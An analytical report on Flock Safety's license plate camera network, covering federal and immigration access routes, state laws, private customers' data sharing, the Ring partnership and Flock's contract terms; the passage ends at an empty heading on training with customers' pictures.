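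All of these studies measure the effect of having cameras, but the dispute over National Lookup is about sharing what the cameras record. A town might get the whole 11% reduction in car theft from its own cameras and the national hotlist, without letting anyone else search its plate reads. Flock switched off National Lookup for every agency in California in March 2025 but left the cameras running, so researchers could test the effect of sharing by checking whether police there solved fewer cases afterwards than similar departments in other states. The test would be imperfect because sharing within California continued, but it would be far more informative than another survey of Flock's customers.

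## How data reaches federal agencies

The argument over federal access to Flock is mostly about immigration enforcement, which two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carry out. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) includes the Border Patrol. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country, and its investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), has historically dealt with crimes such as trafficking and child exploitation. Federal agencies have searched local plate reads through their own accounts, sometimes on cameras that local police had deliberately given them access to. They have also asked local officers to run searches on their behalf. ICE can also put a plate on a hotlist that local police cameras check.

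### The pilot accounts

In July 2025 Langley publicly denied that Flock had active federal contracts. A month later, journalists at 9News in Colorado and at 404 Media revealed that CBP had accounts on the system, according to the timeline on fuckflock.pages.dev. Langley (2025) then confirmed in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that Flock had run "limited pilots" with CBP and HSI. He wrote that these were for fighting human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, that Flock had "communicated poorly", and that it had paused all the pilots.

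According to a Flock post from January 2026, the CBP pilot ran from 9 May to 24 August 2025. In *The Platform*, van Pelt quotes Flock's explanation in the post that pilots let prospective customers test the product before committing to it. The pilots were therefore also sales trials, and they used data that belonged to other customers.

The best evidence of how CBP used its accounts is the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). The researchers requested records from 48 police agencies in Washington state and analysed records from 31. According to their appendix, they had logs of outside searches for 22 agencies, and the logs from 17 of these included searches by the Border Patrol. Those searches ran from at least 9 May to 24 August, the dates Flock later gave for the pilot.

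Dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches covering thousands of networks across the country. Some gave reasons that suggest a criminal case, such as narcotics trafficking or money laundering. Others entered "immigration" or a vague term such as "targeting". The Border Patrol therefore did not limit its searches to trafficking and fentanyl, whatever Flock intended.

Ten of the 17 agencies had never agreed to share data with the Border Patrol. The researchers call this "back door" access and suggest two possible explanations. Flock may have given the Border Patrol access to the whole system, or the ten departments may have opted in to National Lookup without realising that the Border Patrol was part of it.

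The second explanation seems more likely. Police in Renton shared one-to-one with nobody outside Washington, yet agencies from around the country searched their cameras, as one would expect if Renton had joined National Lookup. Olympia's police also shared only within the state, and their log contains no Border Patrol searches. In a December 2025 Flock training video that van Pelt describes, an employee says Olympia is not enrolled in the statewide or national lookup. In October 2025, Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) said the company had removed federal agencies from both lookups, so they must previously have been in them.

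If this is right, the Border Patrol did not need secret access, but the departments still had little say. They had joined a pool to exchange data with other police, and Flock gave a federal agency access to it. Langley conceded that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users. FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report states federal immigration agencies accessing WA police cams* reported that at least two Washington departments were unaware of the access. Flock nevertheless claimed in its October statement that it "never shares customer data without their knowledge or permission".

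BGR also reported that outsiders had accessed the data of customers who had explicitly declined to join National Lookup. The Washington records neither confirm this nor rule it out, because they don't show which departments had enabled National Lookup.

### Cameras that local police opened to federal agencies

Eight of the Washington agencies shared directly with the Border Patrol in 2025: the sheriff's office in Benton County and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima. Flock said at the time that CBP had sent sharing requests to many jurisdictions and that many had accepted.

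Police decide whether to accept a request, but other people in the city could easily miss that decision. A detailed report from Yakima's system shows that the police began sharing with the Border Patrol and HSI at 6:03 p.m. on 19 May 2025. A simpler report with the same date lists neither agency. A council member who asked for the list of sharing partners and received the simpler report would have concluded that the city shared with no immigration agency.

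Fourteen of the 31 agencies in the University of Washington Center for Human Rights appendix shared data with the US Postal Inspection Service, more than shared with the Border Patrol. The Inspection Service, the postal service's law enforcement branch, had reportedly begun helping to find people for immigration enforcement. Police in Kent also shared data with the US Marshals. Langley's denial of active federal contracts may still have been accurate, because the CBP pilot shows that an agency can have an account without a contract.

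Flock has since made it harder for local agencies to open this route by accident. In January 2026 it added a single switch that turns off all federal sharing, according to TNW's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days*. In March, Langley's *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* (2026) announced that federal agencies were joining the platform under new conditions. A local agency must first turn on a setting, off by default, that makes it visible to federal users. The federal agency must then request access, and the local agency must accept. Flock hides agencies in California and Virginia from federal users altogether.

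These steps are a real improvement on 2025, when an administrator could open a city's cameras to the Border Patrol by accepting one request. But the public can't tell who the federal customers are. Langley wrote that Flock has no contracts with ICE or other DHS agencies, but that some of its contracts are "law enforcement sensitive" and it can't discuss them. His denial doesn't cover the FBI, the Marshals or the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which are part of the Justice Department.

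State lawmakers in West Virginia have also pressed Flock on who receives its data. In August 2026 a company representative told them that sharing agreements are between law enforcement agencies, which must opt in (West Virginia Legislature, 2026). Some members found his answers unsatisfactory, so on 9 November they questioned Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, and Matt Fanto, its director of product security and privacy. *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that much of the hour and a half was about access and safeguards. Haley first said he didn't know how many customers Flock had in the state, then estimated "around 10, possibly now 11". Under the rules Flock announced in March, any police agency among those customers can choose to give a federal agency access to its cameras through one-to-one sharing.

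### Local officers who search for federal agencies

A federal agent without a Flock account can ask a local officer to run a search. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* brought this practice to wide attention in May 2025 when it counted more than 4,000 lookups. BGR described all of them as searches on behalf of federal authorities, but the count also included searches with "a potential immigration focus", some of which local police may have run for their own purposes.

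The count is incomplete too. It comes from the log of one police department, in Danville, Illinois. As The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* points out, the count therefore leaves out every search that did not cover Danville's cameras. Like EFF's count of protest searches, it also misses searches with a vague reason, so the true number was probably higher. But the log doesn't show how many of the searches ICE requested.

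Some agencies have confirmed such requests. The sheriff's office in Warren County, which ran more immigration searches than any other agency in Virginia, said it ran them because federal immigration agents had asked. Stanley reports that the office's spokesman said an analyst there "works closely with all federal partners" and that the sharing had since ended. This is better evidence than a word in a log because it comes from the agency that ran the searches.

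In Washington State, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights found thousands of searches by police from around the country with reasons such as "ICE" or "criminal alien", but only one case of a Washington agency searching explicitly for ICE. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office searched 89 networks twice and gave "ICE" as the reason. The searches covered a little more than the previous day and reached the cameras of at least ten other departments. The researchers think this almost certainly violated Keep Washington Working, a state law that bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. They are probably right, but the one-word reason is weak evidence because ICE also investigates crimes.

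Requests from HSI are even harder to classify. Several Washington departments logged searches such as "HSI assist", which could have been for drug or trafficking cases. But the university's researchers cite a report that about 90% of HSI's investigators had moved to deportation work since January 2025. Federal agents also emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 to ask whether anyone could run a Flock search for them, and officers from several departments did, according to the Seattle blog DivestSPD. An officer who answers such an email may not know what the search is for.

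The practice began before Flock became prominent. Stanley recalls that the ACLU of Northern California described in 2019 how ICE got data from a competing Motorola system, in part through friendly local officers. The same can happen with any database that thousands of officers can search, so replacing Flock with another company's network would not in itself prevent it.

Some officers have gone further and let a federal agent use their department's system. According to fuckflock.pages.dev, an ATF agent used the Loveland, Colorado, police department's account in June 2025 for searches that listed "ICE" as the reason, and police in nearby Boulder responded by leaving National Lookup. *Warrants for Flock searches?* (Horsley, 2026) reports that a detective in Louisville, Kentucky, faced discipline for letting a federal agent run unauthorised immigration searches on the city's system. Such searches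 would appear in other agencies' logs as searches by the local police.

Flock data can also reach federal agencies through task forces, because a sheriff's deputy on an FBI task force works on federal cases but may keep a local Flock login. Van Pelt describes a December 2025 robbery case in Houston in which such an investigator swore that he had searched Flock for two cars. The logs contain 167 searches for the two plates by other local users that November, but none from the account that seems to be his. Van Pelt suspects that he used somebody else's login or a route that left no record. The more ordinary explanation is that a colleague ran the searches and the affidavit was loosely worded. Either way, a task force officer showed the Flock images to a suspect at the FBI's Houston office. Few people would object to this in a robbery case, but the same arrangement would work for an immigration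 case.

Such searches will now be harder for outsiders to detect. According to van Pelt, Flock told customers in December 2025 that it was removing officers' names, the plates they searched and their typed reasons from audit logs. That same month, an FBI office forwarded a police bulletin advising officers to keep their reasons "as vague as permissible". A drop in searches marked "ICE" in later logs won't prove that officers are running fewer searches for ICE.

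### The immigration hotlist

A hotlist works without a federal agent running a search. The FBI's national hotlists include one called "Immigration Violator" (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). Local police add stolen cars and missing persons to the other lists, but only ICE can enter or maintain records on this one.

The list covers people whom the government deported for drug trafficking, firearms trafficking or serious violent crimes. It also covers foreign-born people who have violated immigration law, including those for whom ICE has an administrative warrant. ICE agents issue these warrants without a judge. If ICE has reasonable grounds to believe that a person on the list drives a certain car, it may add the car's plate.

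An administrator at a local police department selects FBI lists from a menu in Flock's software. If the administrator selects "Immigration Violator", the department's officers get alerts for cars on that list. Flock told EFF that ICE doesn't get an alert, but an officer may call ICE. Some local police also help enforce immigration law under formal agreements, known as 287(g) agreements, and may stop the car themselves.

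EFF argues that using this list is immigration enforcement. The menu, as EFF describes it, offers the list as a single item, so a department that wants to know only when someone deported for a violent crime has returned to town apparently can't leave out people whose only violation is civil.

Police in Sparks, Nevada, used the list while stating on their transparency portal that immigration enforcement was a prohibited use. This may have been an oversight, since the setting is one checkbox in a long menu, but anyone who relied on the portal would have been misled. EFF received answers from 13 agencies, some with the list switched on and some with it off, which is too few to estimate how common its use is nationally. Police in Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio, refused to disclose their settings.

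### How "no direct access" can be true

In a Flock Safety statement on 19 June 2025 that also defended the Johnson County search, Langley wrote that cooperation with federal agencies was "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Local police do decide whether to help a federal agent with a case, but Flock had decided to give CBP accounts, in a pilot that began almost six weeks before the statement.

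The January 2026 post made the narrower claim that "ICE does not have direct access to Flock cameras, systems, or data." This can be literally true if direct access means that an ICE employee logs in to an ICE account. The pilots had ended by then, and Flock says it has no contract with ICE. The claim would be misleading as a description of the past, because HSI is part of ICE and had taken part in a pilot. It also does not cover data that ICE gets through someone else.

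| Route | Who uses Flock | Is this direct federal access? | What now limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot account | A federal agent | Yes | Flock ended the pilots in August 2025 |
| One-to-one sharing | A federal agent, on cameras that a local agency has opened | Yes | Off by default; blocked in California and Virginia |
| Search on request | A local officer | No | Word filters in some states; local policy |
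| Borrowed account | A federal agent, under a local department's name | Yes, but the log doesn't show it | Mandatory two-step login since August 2026, unless the officer helps |
| Immigration hotlist | The software, then a local officer | No | The local agency can untick the list |

Most of Flock's changes address the first two routes. The filters apply to searches on request, blocking terms related to civil immigration enforcement where state law forbids searches for that purpose. They will stop an officer from another state who doesn't know the law, but not one who disguises the reason for the search. The offence limits that Langley announced in August 2026 have the same weakness. Neither measure should affect the hotlist, because nobody enters a reason when a car triggers an alert.

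Federal agencies may also be able to get data directly from Flock. Stanley reported in October 2025 that the company's standard contract allowed it to disclose a customer's data "for investigative purposes", even if the customer had restricted sharing. He doesn't cite a case in which Flock used this clause to give data to a federal agency. Boston's police had the clause changed.

### State laws and what happened when agencies broke them

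States can't direct ICE, but they can restrict what their own police and the companies they hire do with license plate reads. Illinois and California both did so before 2025, and in both states data reached agencies that should not have had it.

Illinois requires police from other states to declare in writing that they won't use its data to enforce laws on abortion or immigration. Flock built this declaration into its software in 2024. By June 2025, the company had learned that some agencies outside Illinois were searching for prohibited reasons anyway, and it added the first of its word filters. In August, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access to Illinois plate reads through National Lookup, according to the police oversight board's paper published by the City of Berkeley (2026). The state ordered Flock to end CBP's access,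 and Flock paused its federal pilots the same month.

California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025, accusing it of systematically and illegally sharing Flock data with federal agencies, according to the Berkeley board's paper. Oakland faced a lawsuit over its Flock data a month later.

The two states held different parties responsible. California's suit fits Flock's view that sharing is a local decision, which makes a city responsible if it shares illegally. The Illinois audit treated Flock as responsible for whom it admitted to the network. The Illinois approach seems fairer for the CBP pilot, because a police department could hardly be expected to exclude a federal agency it didn't know was on the network. That reasoning doesn't apply to a city that knowingly keeps sharing.

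BGR listed Washington among the states whose laws prohibited sharing with federal agencies. The prohibition was less clear when the Border Patrol ran its searches in 2025, because the state had no law specifically on plate readers. The Keep Washington Working Act barred police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement, but a department that had only left a setting on could argue that it had used none. The Herald reported that state senator Marko Liias thought the federal access violated the spirit of the law, if not the letter.

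The Driver Privacy Act of 2026 closed much of this gap. According to the campaign site Fuck Flock, it bans the use of plate readers for immigration enforcement and for enforcement against reproductive healthcare, forbids collecting data near clinics and places of worship, and limits data retention to 21 days. The retention limit may be the most reliable of these rules, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding out why an officer ran a search.

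None of these laws can be enforced unless someone reads the logs. When the university's researchers asked for records of outside searches, Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused, arguing that the reports weren't public records because the agencies had not reviewed them. Sedro-Woolley said it had never run the reports. If these accounts were accurate, the cities could not have known whether the Border Patrol was searching their cameras.

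### Agencies that choose to cooperate

In much of the country, local police may legally help immigration authorities, and some see it as part of their job. Others don't want to be involved in deportations but work with federal agents on serious crime. Langley's June 2025 statement gives examples. HSI and police in Taylor, Michigan, used Flock in an investigation that led to the arrest of seven people for preying on children. The FBI and local police used it to find suspects in a $12 million jewellery robbery in Denver.

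In March 2026 Langley added that federal agencies exist partly to connect the country's about 18,000 separate police agencies, many of them very small, when a suspect crosses state lines. He pointed out that nearly all of Flock's competitors have federal contracts and argued that agencies would turn to companies with fewer safeguards if Flock refused to work with them.

The criminal cases are a good reason for local and federal police to cooperate, but they don't show that federal agencies need their own accounts. Langley describes the local police in these cases as Flock customers who chose to work with federal authorities. They could have run each search themselves, with a case number, and handed over the results. The best argument for direct sharing is that this would be slower when a suspect is moving fast.

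When local police run a search for a federal agency, the results can be used in a child abuse case or a deportation. Banning all such searches would block help with some of the cases Langley describes, but a state that allows them only for criminal investigations has to trust the stated reason for each search.

Leaving the choice to each community is also a problem because the main attraction of Flock's network is that agencies can search each other's data. A sheriff in a state that welcomes cooperation with ICE may lawfully search for an immigrant's car. If he searches nationwide, he also searches the cameras of towns that have decided against helping ICE, unless those towns have left the network or a filter catches the reason he gives. The Washington logs contain thousands of such searches.

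Members of Congress have been asking about this for more than a year. Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025) wrote to Langley in August 2025 about federal and local misuse of the cameras. A year later Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave Flock until 8 September 2026 to produce documents on who has access to drivers' data and how. "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built," he wrote (Office of Senator Hawley, *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, 2026). At a hearing of his subcommittee on 23 September, senators of both parties said the network could violate constitutional privacy rights (News From The States, *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say*, 2026). Flock could tell Congress which federal agencies have accounts. But its logs don't reliably show how often ICE agents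 ask local officers to run searches on their behalf, so Congress would have to ask ICE.

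## What private customers collect, see and share

Police also search Flock cameras that shops, housing developments and other private customers pay for. Flock tells these customers that they alone decide whether to give police access. It tells the public that these customers never see police data.

### Who the private customers are

In June 2025 Flock said it had more than 1,000 business partners. They included four of the ten largest American retailers, seven of the ten largest shopping malls and ten of the 40 largest health systems, according to Flock Safety's *Flock Launches First-Ever Business Network to Strengthen Private Sector Security Collaboration* (2025), which does not name them. Police records identify Lowe's and Home Depot as customers, and Flock has published a customer story about Academy Sports, a sporting goods chain. Flock also markets to places of worship.

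Homeowners' associations are harder to count because, as private bodies, they don't have to answer public records requests. The Intercept's *License Plate Surveillance, Courtesy of Your Homeowners Association* (2023) found more than 200 with Flock cameras, and the true number was probably much higher. Flock Safety (2025) advises that residents without an association can form a company and buy cameras through it. In Coral Gate, Florida, one resident's initiative led to ten cameras being installed in 2018. A former neighbour told The Intercept that the organisers "wouldn't let anyone opt out". The cameras have since been removed.

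Schools and universities can be either police or private customers. The University of North Texas's own police department uses Flock as a police agency. Lookout News reports that 62 cameras around the University of Arizona feed Flock's national network and that city police policies don't cover them. A school's alerts can also cover more than crime. A Flock Safety brochure shows sample campus alerts for stolen cars, along with one that reads "Suspended Student Entered Campus".

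### A housing development

When a homeowners' association puts a plate reader at each entrance, only "limited members of the board" can open the footage, according to Flock Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which Flock wrote for associations to give residents. The Town of Zionsville, Indiana, tells residents that an association's administrator can see only the association's own cameras. After a break-in, a board member can look through that night's pictures, download some and give them to police. If the association also has Flock video cameras, it can get an alert when somebody enters the pool area or a sports court after hours.

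Most cars that pass the gate belong to residents, so Flock offers a Safe List. A resident submits a street address and plate number, and the software labels pictures of that car "resident" so the board can filter them out of a search. Flock Safety says residents who want their cars removed from the footage altogether have to tick a separate box.

The Safe List gives residents some privacy, but it doesn't protect visitors such as a cleaner, a home nurse or a resident's new boyfriend, who are the people left after residents are filtered out. It also gives the system the addresses that go with residents' plates. Flock says it doesn't collect addresses through its plate readers, which is accurate because residents type them in.

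The board decides whether to connect the local police. If it does, officers receive an alert whenever a car on the FBI's hotlist drives in. This appeals to police because gated developments are normally hard for them to watch. In 2021 Flock's marketing director wrote to a police sergeant in Lakeway, Texas, that the company typically starts "with neighborhood HOAs" when it works with police agencies. The sergeant had already told Flock that he was "planting a bug in the ear" of the association for the town's biggest subdivision.

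Homeowners association (HOA) boards mostly say they buy the cameras because of break-ins and car theft. In *Why our HOA Boards have chosen Flock Automatic Licenses Plate Reader Cameras*, Parsons and Matthews (2023), then presidents of two Texas associations, explain why their boards chose Flock. They write that plates are the evidence police ask for most often after such crimes. Several of their sentences are identical to Flock's text for associations, so the article is better evidence of Flock's sales pitch than of what the two boards discussed. The boards may still have been worried about crime themselves.

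Residents often complain that they weren't consulted. In August 2026, people in Indigo Lake Estates, north of Houston, said they had little chance to object before cameras went up at all three entrances (ABC13 Houston's *'It's an invasion of privacy'* (2026)). The same month, residents of the Shadow Lake development in Brentwood, California, said they had only recently learned of four cameras there, which their association disputes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Neighbors raise privacy concerns after Brentwood HOA installs Flock cameras* (2026).

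Dave Maass of EFF told The Intercept that homeowners' associations have no training in policing, data protection or cybersecurity. Paula Franzese, a law professor who studies associations, warned that some boards enforce their rules too zealously. A board member could use the gate camera to see when a neighbour comes home or who stays the night. This is a risk rather than a documented pattern, since the stalking case The Intercept cites involved a police officer in Kansas. But the checks on board members are weaker than those on police. Flock logs private customers' searches, but its new requirements for case codes and Audit Assistance, the tool that flags unusual searches, apply only to police, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026).

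### A retail chain

A chain's security team can search across its cameras in many car parks. Flock Safety's *The Flock Business Network* (2025) gives the example of a gang that buys expensive televisions, returns the boxes with broken sets inside and keeps the good ones. Staff at one shop see the gang leave in a large, light-coloured SUV with a Cowboys sticker, but nobody gets the plate number.

1. A security officer types the description into FreeForm and finds a picture that shows the plate.
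2. The officer searches for the plate and adds it to the chain's own hotlist.
3. The software shows that other retailers nearby have flagged the same vehicle, and gives the officer contact details for their security staff.
4. The retailers put their video, sightings and times into one case file and give it to police.

This is the best argument for the system. Each shop sees only its own loss from the fraud, and police may not have time to find out that the cases are connected.

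Flock introduced sharing for private customers in stages, and each feature is optional. Flock Safety's *Plate Matching* (2024) describes the first version, in which two businesses that put the same plate on their hotlists each got an email with the other's contact details. The Business Network, launched in June 2025, lets companies share "limited license plate detection data" within industry groups. Flock also connected its plate readers to ThinkLP, software for managing shop theft cases. An investigator can add a car to a hotlist in ThinkLP, and everyone subscribed to that list gets an alert when a Flock camera next detects the car.

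EFF calls the Business Network "unregulated data sharing" among private security clients. Stanley of the ACLU compares shared hotlists to the private blacklists companies once kept, and argues that plate readers make such lists much easier to run. A shop can list a car even if no one has been charged with or convicted of a crime. If a guard lists a car by mistake, other shops may start watching the driver, who has no obvious way to find out why. Flock explains on its pages how a business adds a plate, but not how an innocent driver can get one removed.

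Shops also give police access to their cameras. EFF obtained records from the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, the same office that searched nationwide for the woman who had had an abortion. 404 Media's *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras* reports that the office could search cameras at 173 Lowe's sites around the country. It also had access to cameras and microphones that detect gunshots at dozens of Home Depots in Texas.

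Flock told 404 Media that private cameras have more restrictive sharing options than police cameras. Home Depot shared only its Texas cameras with the Texas sheriff's office. But the office could search cameras in Lowe's car parks across the country, which is close to a national lookup for that chain. The records don't show how often deputies used this access or how many other agencies had it.

Home Depot says it uses the cameras to prevent theft and protect customers and staff, and that it does not give federal law enforcement access to them. SlashGear's *Yes, Home Depot And Lowe's Have Flock Cameras In Their Parking Lots* calls the claim about federal access only partially correct, because local police can pass the data on. Home Depot's claim may still be true as worded, as may Flock's statement that ICE has no direct access.

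In 2026, some shareholders asked both companies to report on how they assess the risks to customers' privacy from sharing plate data. Both boards resisted, according to The American Prospect.

### Does police data ever reach private customers?

In a handout for a city council, Flock Safety said private customers "can never access National or Statewide Lookup" and called the sharing "one-way". In July 2025 the company told New Mexico legislators that private customers "never have access to government data or hotlists".

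The evidence on plate reads supports the rule. Flock's product pages describe private customers searching their own cameras and exchanging data with other businesses, but never searching a police department's cameras. The Johnson County records show data going from shops to police. None of this rules out an officer looking up a plate as a favour to a shop's security manager.

It is less clear whether private customers' guards receive alerts based on police hotlists. Flock Safety's *The Hotlist* (2023) says that businesses and private communities have no access to the FBI's database, but also that Flock alerts "local law enforcement agencies or on-site security" when a wanted suspect passes a camera. If guards received an alert about a car on the FBI's list, they would learn something from a police database without having access to it. The page is probably describing two kinds of alert as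 one: FBI matches, which go to police, and matches with a customer's own list, which can also go to its guards. Flock's advice to homeowners' associations fits this reading, since it mentions only police as recipients of the FBI alerts.

Flock's statements about whether private customers can use their own hotlists have been unreliable. In March 2023 it told The Intercept that private camera owners couldn't use hotlists directly and could only refer plates to police. The ACLU had reported that they could, and some associations had boasted of having the feature. The ACLU's description was right by August 2024 at the latest, because Plate Matching depends on businesses creating their own hotlists.

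A private customer can also have alerts from such a list sent to police. Flock Safety's *Government Agency Agreement*, a contract for police departments, provides for notifications to the agency "upon the instructions of Non-Agency End User". The officer who receives an alert still has to decide whether the shop's or the board's suspicion justifies acting on it.

### What a private owner signs

Flock told private organisations in May 2026 that they can revoke police access at any time and that nobody can re-share their data without permission. Flock Safety's *Licensor Data Sharing Memorandum of Understanding*, a template on the Tulsa police website, gives owners less control. Owners who sign it must give 30 days' notice to end it, and police agencies may share the data with other agencies or emergency services "for any emergency purpose". It limits Flock's liability to the fees paid under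 the agreement or $100, whichever is greater.

The owner also gives Flock a perpetual licence to view, copy, modify and distribute the data to provide its services, which seems hard to reconcile with an agreement that either side can end in 30 days. The template is undated, and Flock may have replaced it. An owner may also be able to switch off sharing in the software immediately, even if the contract runs for another 30 days. But an owner who signed this document and relied on the May 2026 promise would have a weaker position than they thought.

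### Which rules apply to a private camera

When police search a private camera, they use a record that the city's own rules may never have covered.

| | City camera | Private camera that police can search |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | Usually the city council | The association's board or the company |
| How long Flock keeps plate reads | 30 days by default; seven for new police customers since August 2026 | The owner's own terms; 30 days for associations in 2025 |
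| Public records requests | The city has to answer them | The owner doesn't, but police hold records of their access |
| Limits on the offences for which outside police may search | Available | Promised for later in 2026 |

Because retention periods differ, a new police customer that keeps its own plate reads for seven days can search an association's reads from four weeks ago, unless state law or the department's policy forbids the search.

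In January 2021, Lakeway's police chief and the Rough Hollow Homeowners Association agreed, without a vote, to install eight plate readers, some of them on public roads. The mayor learned of them about six months later, after they had sent police more than a dozen alerts. He told the council that the city had a surveillance system "with no information and no policies, procedures, or protections". The chief later resigned at the city's request, and the mayor said the cameras were one of several matters in which the chief had exceeded his authority.

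A city can write its rules to cover private feeds too. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board reviewed whether the city's plans for "Community Video Streams" complied with its surveillance ordinance. Cities can also secure police access through grants. In 2021, Rancho Palos Verdes, California, gave 14 associations grants for cameras on condition that the sheriff's department could find, view and download the recordings. An association that accepts such a grant has chosen to share, but it is less free to stop sharing than Flock's wording suggests.

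In Fort Worth, Texas, cameras for homeowners' associations were improperly placed on city property and kept operating despite a cease-and-desist order from the state police. An assistant city manager wanted only police to receive the data, KERA News (2024) reported, though the associations would still have been paying for the cameras.

In California, a state law called SB34 applies to associations and companies as well as to police. According to Flock Safety's *California SB34* (2026), anyone who operates a plate reader there must publish a policy on who may use the data, how they share it and when they delete it. They must also record the time and purpose of each access. The Intercept argues that association boards face no oversight because the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private citizens. It is right about the amendment, but its claim that boards face no oversight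 is too strong for California.

In February 2026 a California appeals court ruled in *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* that a car park operator harms drivers if it collects their plates without the required policy, so they can sue. The court did not decide whether an incomplete policy would cause the same harm, and a later decision narrowed the ruling. The law doesn't require a sign at the entrance, so a shopper would have to look for the policy on the company's website.

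### What a city keeps after it cancels

A city that ends its camera contract may still be able to search private cameras. In Denton, Texas, police control ten Flock cameras, while a local campaign site estimates that there are 61 in the city. Police told the council in September 2024 that if they bought nothing under Flock's new pricing, they would keep free access to cameras at homeowners' associations and apartment complexes but lose the data from other police agencies. *A look at Flock police cameras in Denton* (McPhate, 2026) reports that a subscription to keep that data would have cost about as much as ten cameras. The council approved the cameras in January 2025.

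This was a clever offer by Flock, since a department used to searching its neighbours' data could keep that access and get ten cameras for about the same price. Police also had a good case for the private cameras, because in 2024 they had used data partly from private cameras to find stolen vehicles and people wanted for aggravated kidnapping and family violence.

Under the template agreement, a private owner's sharing with a police agency ends as soon as that agency's own agreement with Flock ends. A city's police therefore lose access to the cameras at shops and housing developments if the city ends every agreement with Flock, but they can still search them if the city only takes down its own cameras and the police keep a free Flock account. The private cameras stay up either way, and a sheriff's office elsewhere can keep searching them if the owners have given it access, so a council can't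 keep its residents' cars out of police searches by cancelling its own contract.

### The Ring partnership

In October 2025 Flock and Ring announced a plan that would have let owners of Ring home doorbells share footage in response to requests from police who use Flock, Fortune (2026) reported. Ring already had a feature called Community Requests, through which police ask camera owners in an area for video of an incident. Police would have received the clips that owners chose to send, and the announced plan did not include live video.

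Stanley objected that Amazon was joining with a mass surveillance company and that Ring's cameras have face recognition. He pointed out that owners who store their video at home, or encrypt it so that Ring can't open it, stay out of such programmes.

Ring's lost-dog advertisement ran during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. Four days later, Ring announced the end of its plan to link with Flock and called it a "joint decision", according to KFYR's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026). The stated reason was that the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". The timing makes the backlash against the advertisement a much better explanation, though the workload may have contributed. The link had never gone live, so no Ring video reached Flock through it.

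Police can still request footage from home cameras despite the cancellation. Ring still runs Community Requests with Axon, Flock's competitor, The Record reports. Flock also has another way to reach home cameras. In Duck, North Carolina, residents can register their cameras with the police through Flock, which marks them on a map that only police can see. Officers ask the owner for any footage they need, according to the Town of Duck's *Flock Safety Home Camera Program*. As with the Ring plan, the owner hears about each request before police see any video. By contrast, a shop or association that opens its plate readers to police gives permission once, and officers can then search without asking again.

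## What Flock itself can see and do with the data

Customers choose which outsiders may search their cameras, but Flock runs the servers that hold the records. The company's contract governs what it may do with those records. Stanley counted at least four changes to the standard terms in the seven months up to 16 February 2026, and Flock announced another revision on 21 August.

### What customers own

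Flock usually answers questions about its role by saying that customers own their data. In its July 2026 post *Customers Own and Control Their Flock Data*, the company adds that customers remain in control "from collection through deletion".

Under the February terms, customers own their "Customer Data" and keep all rights to it. Flock Safety's *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) explains that the term means the images, sound and video from Flock's devices, anything users type into the software, and data that third parties supply at the customer's direction.

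But the customer also grants Flock a licence, which is permission to use something that belongs to someone else. Van Pelt (2026), in *The Deal has been Altered Further*, quotes the clause. The licence is irrevocable and perpetual, so a customer can't withdraw it and it doesn't end with the contract. It covers two purposes:

- Flock may "use and disclose Customer Data to provide the Flock Services".
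- Flock may use Customer Data "to support and improve Flock's products and services".

The first is hard to object to, because Flock has to store pictures somewhere to show them to officers, and it stores them with Amazon. Flock says that "disclose" refers only to sharing data with suppliers like Amazon and with third parties the customer has chosen.

The second is much broader, partly because Customer Data includes what users type. On a plain reading, Flock could use officers' searches to improve its search tools and their cameras' pictures to improve its recognition software.

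Van Pelt, who is not a lawyer, concludes that Flock can use the data "for anything it wants, forever". "Forever" is fair, but "anything" is too broad because the clause names specific purposes. The second purpose lets Flock use the data but does not mention disclosing it. Still, Flock keeps releasing new products and could describe most internal uses of the data as improving them.

Stanley also found that the terms let Flock alone decide how, when and in what format customers get access to the data they own. He cites a report by HaveIBeenFlocked that customers seem to receive low-resolution copies without time stamps. If that is right, a driver may be unable to get the original picture from the police to prove that a camera misread a plate.

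The main changes since December 2025 were these:

| | December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers own | Customer Data, which excluded footage | Customer Data, including footage | No change announced |
| How long Flock's licence lasts | Not described as perpetual | Perpetual | No change announced |
| Training on images | A small fraction, without identifying information | Covered by the right to "improve" products, with no separate limits | No change announced |
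| Sale of Customer Data | Prohibited | Prohibition removed | Flock promises not to sell |
| Flock's liability to a customer | A year's fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | A year's fees, without that exception | No change announced |

In February Flock wrote that customers' ownership "has not changed". This is hard to accept because the December terms defined footage separately and left it out of the data that customers owned. Flock may always have treated footage as its customers' property, but for about two months its standard contract didn't clearly give them ownership of it.

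### Training on customers' pictures

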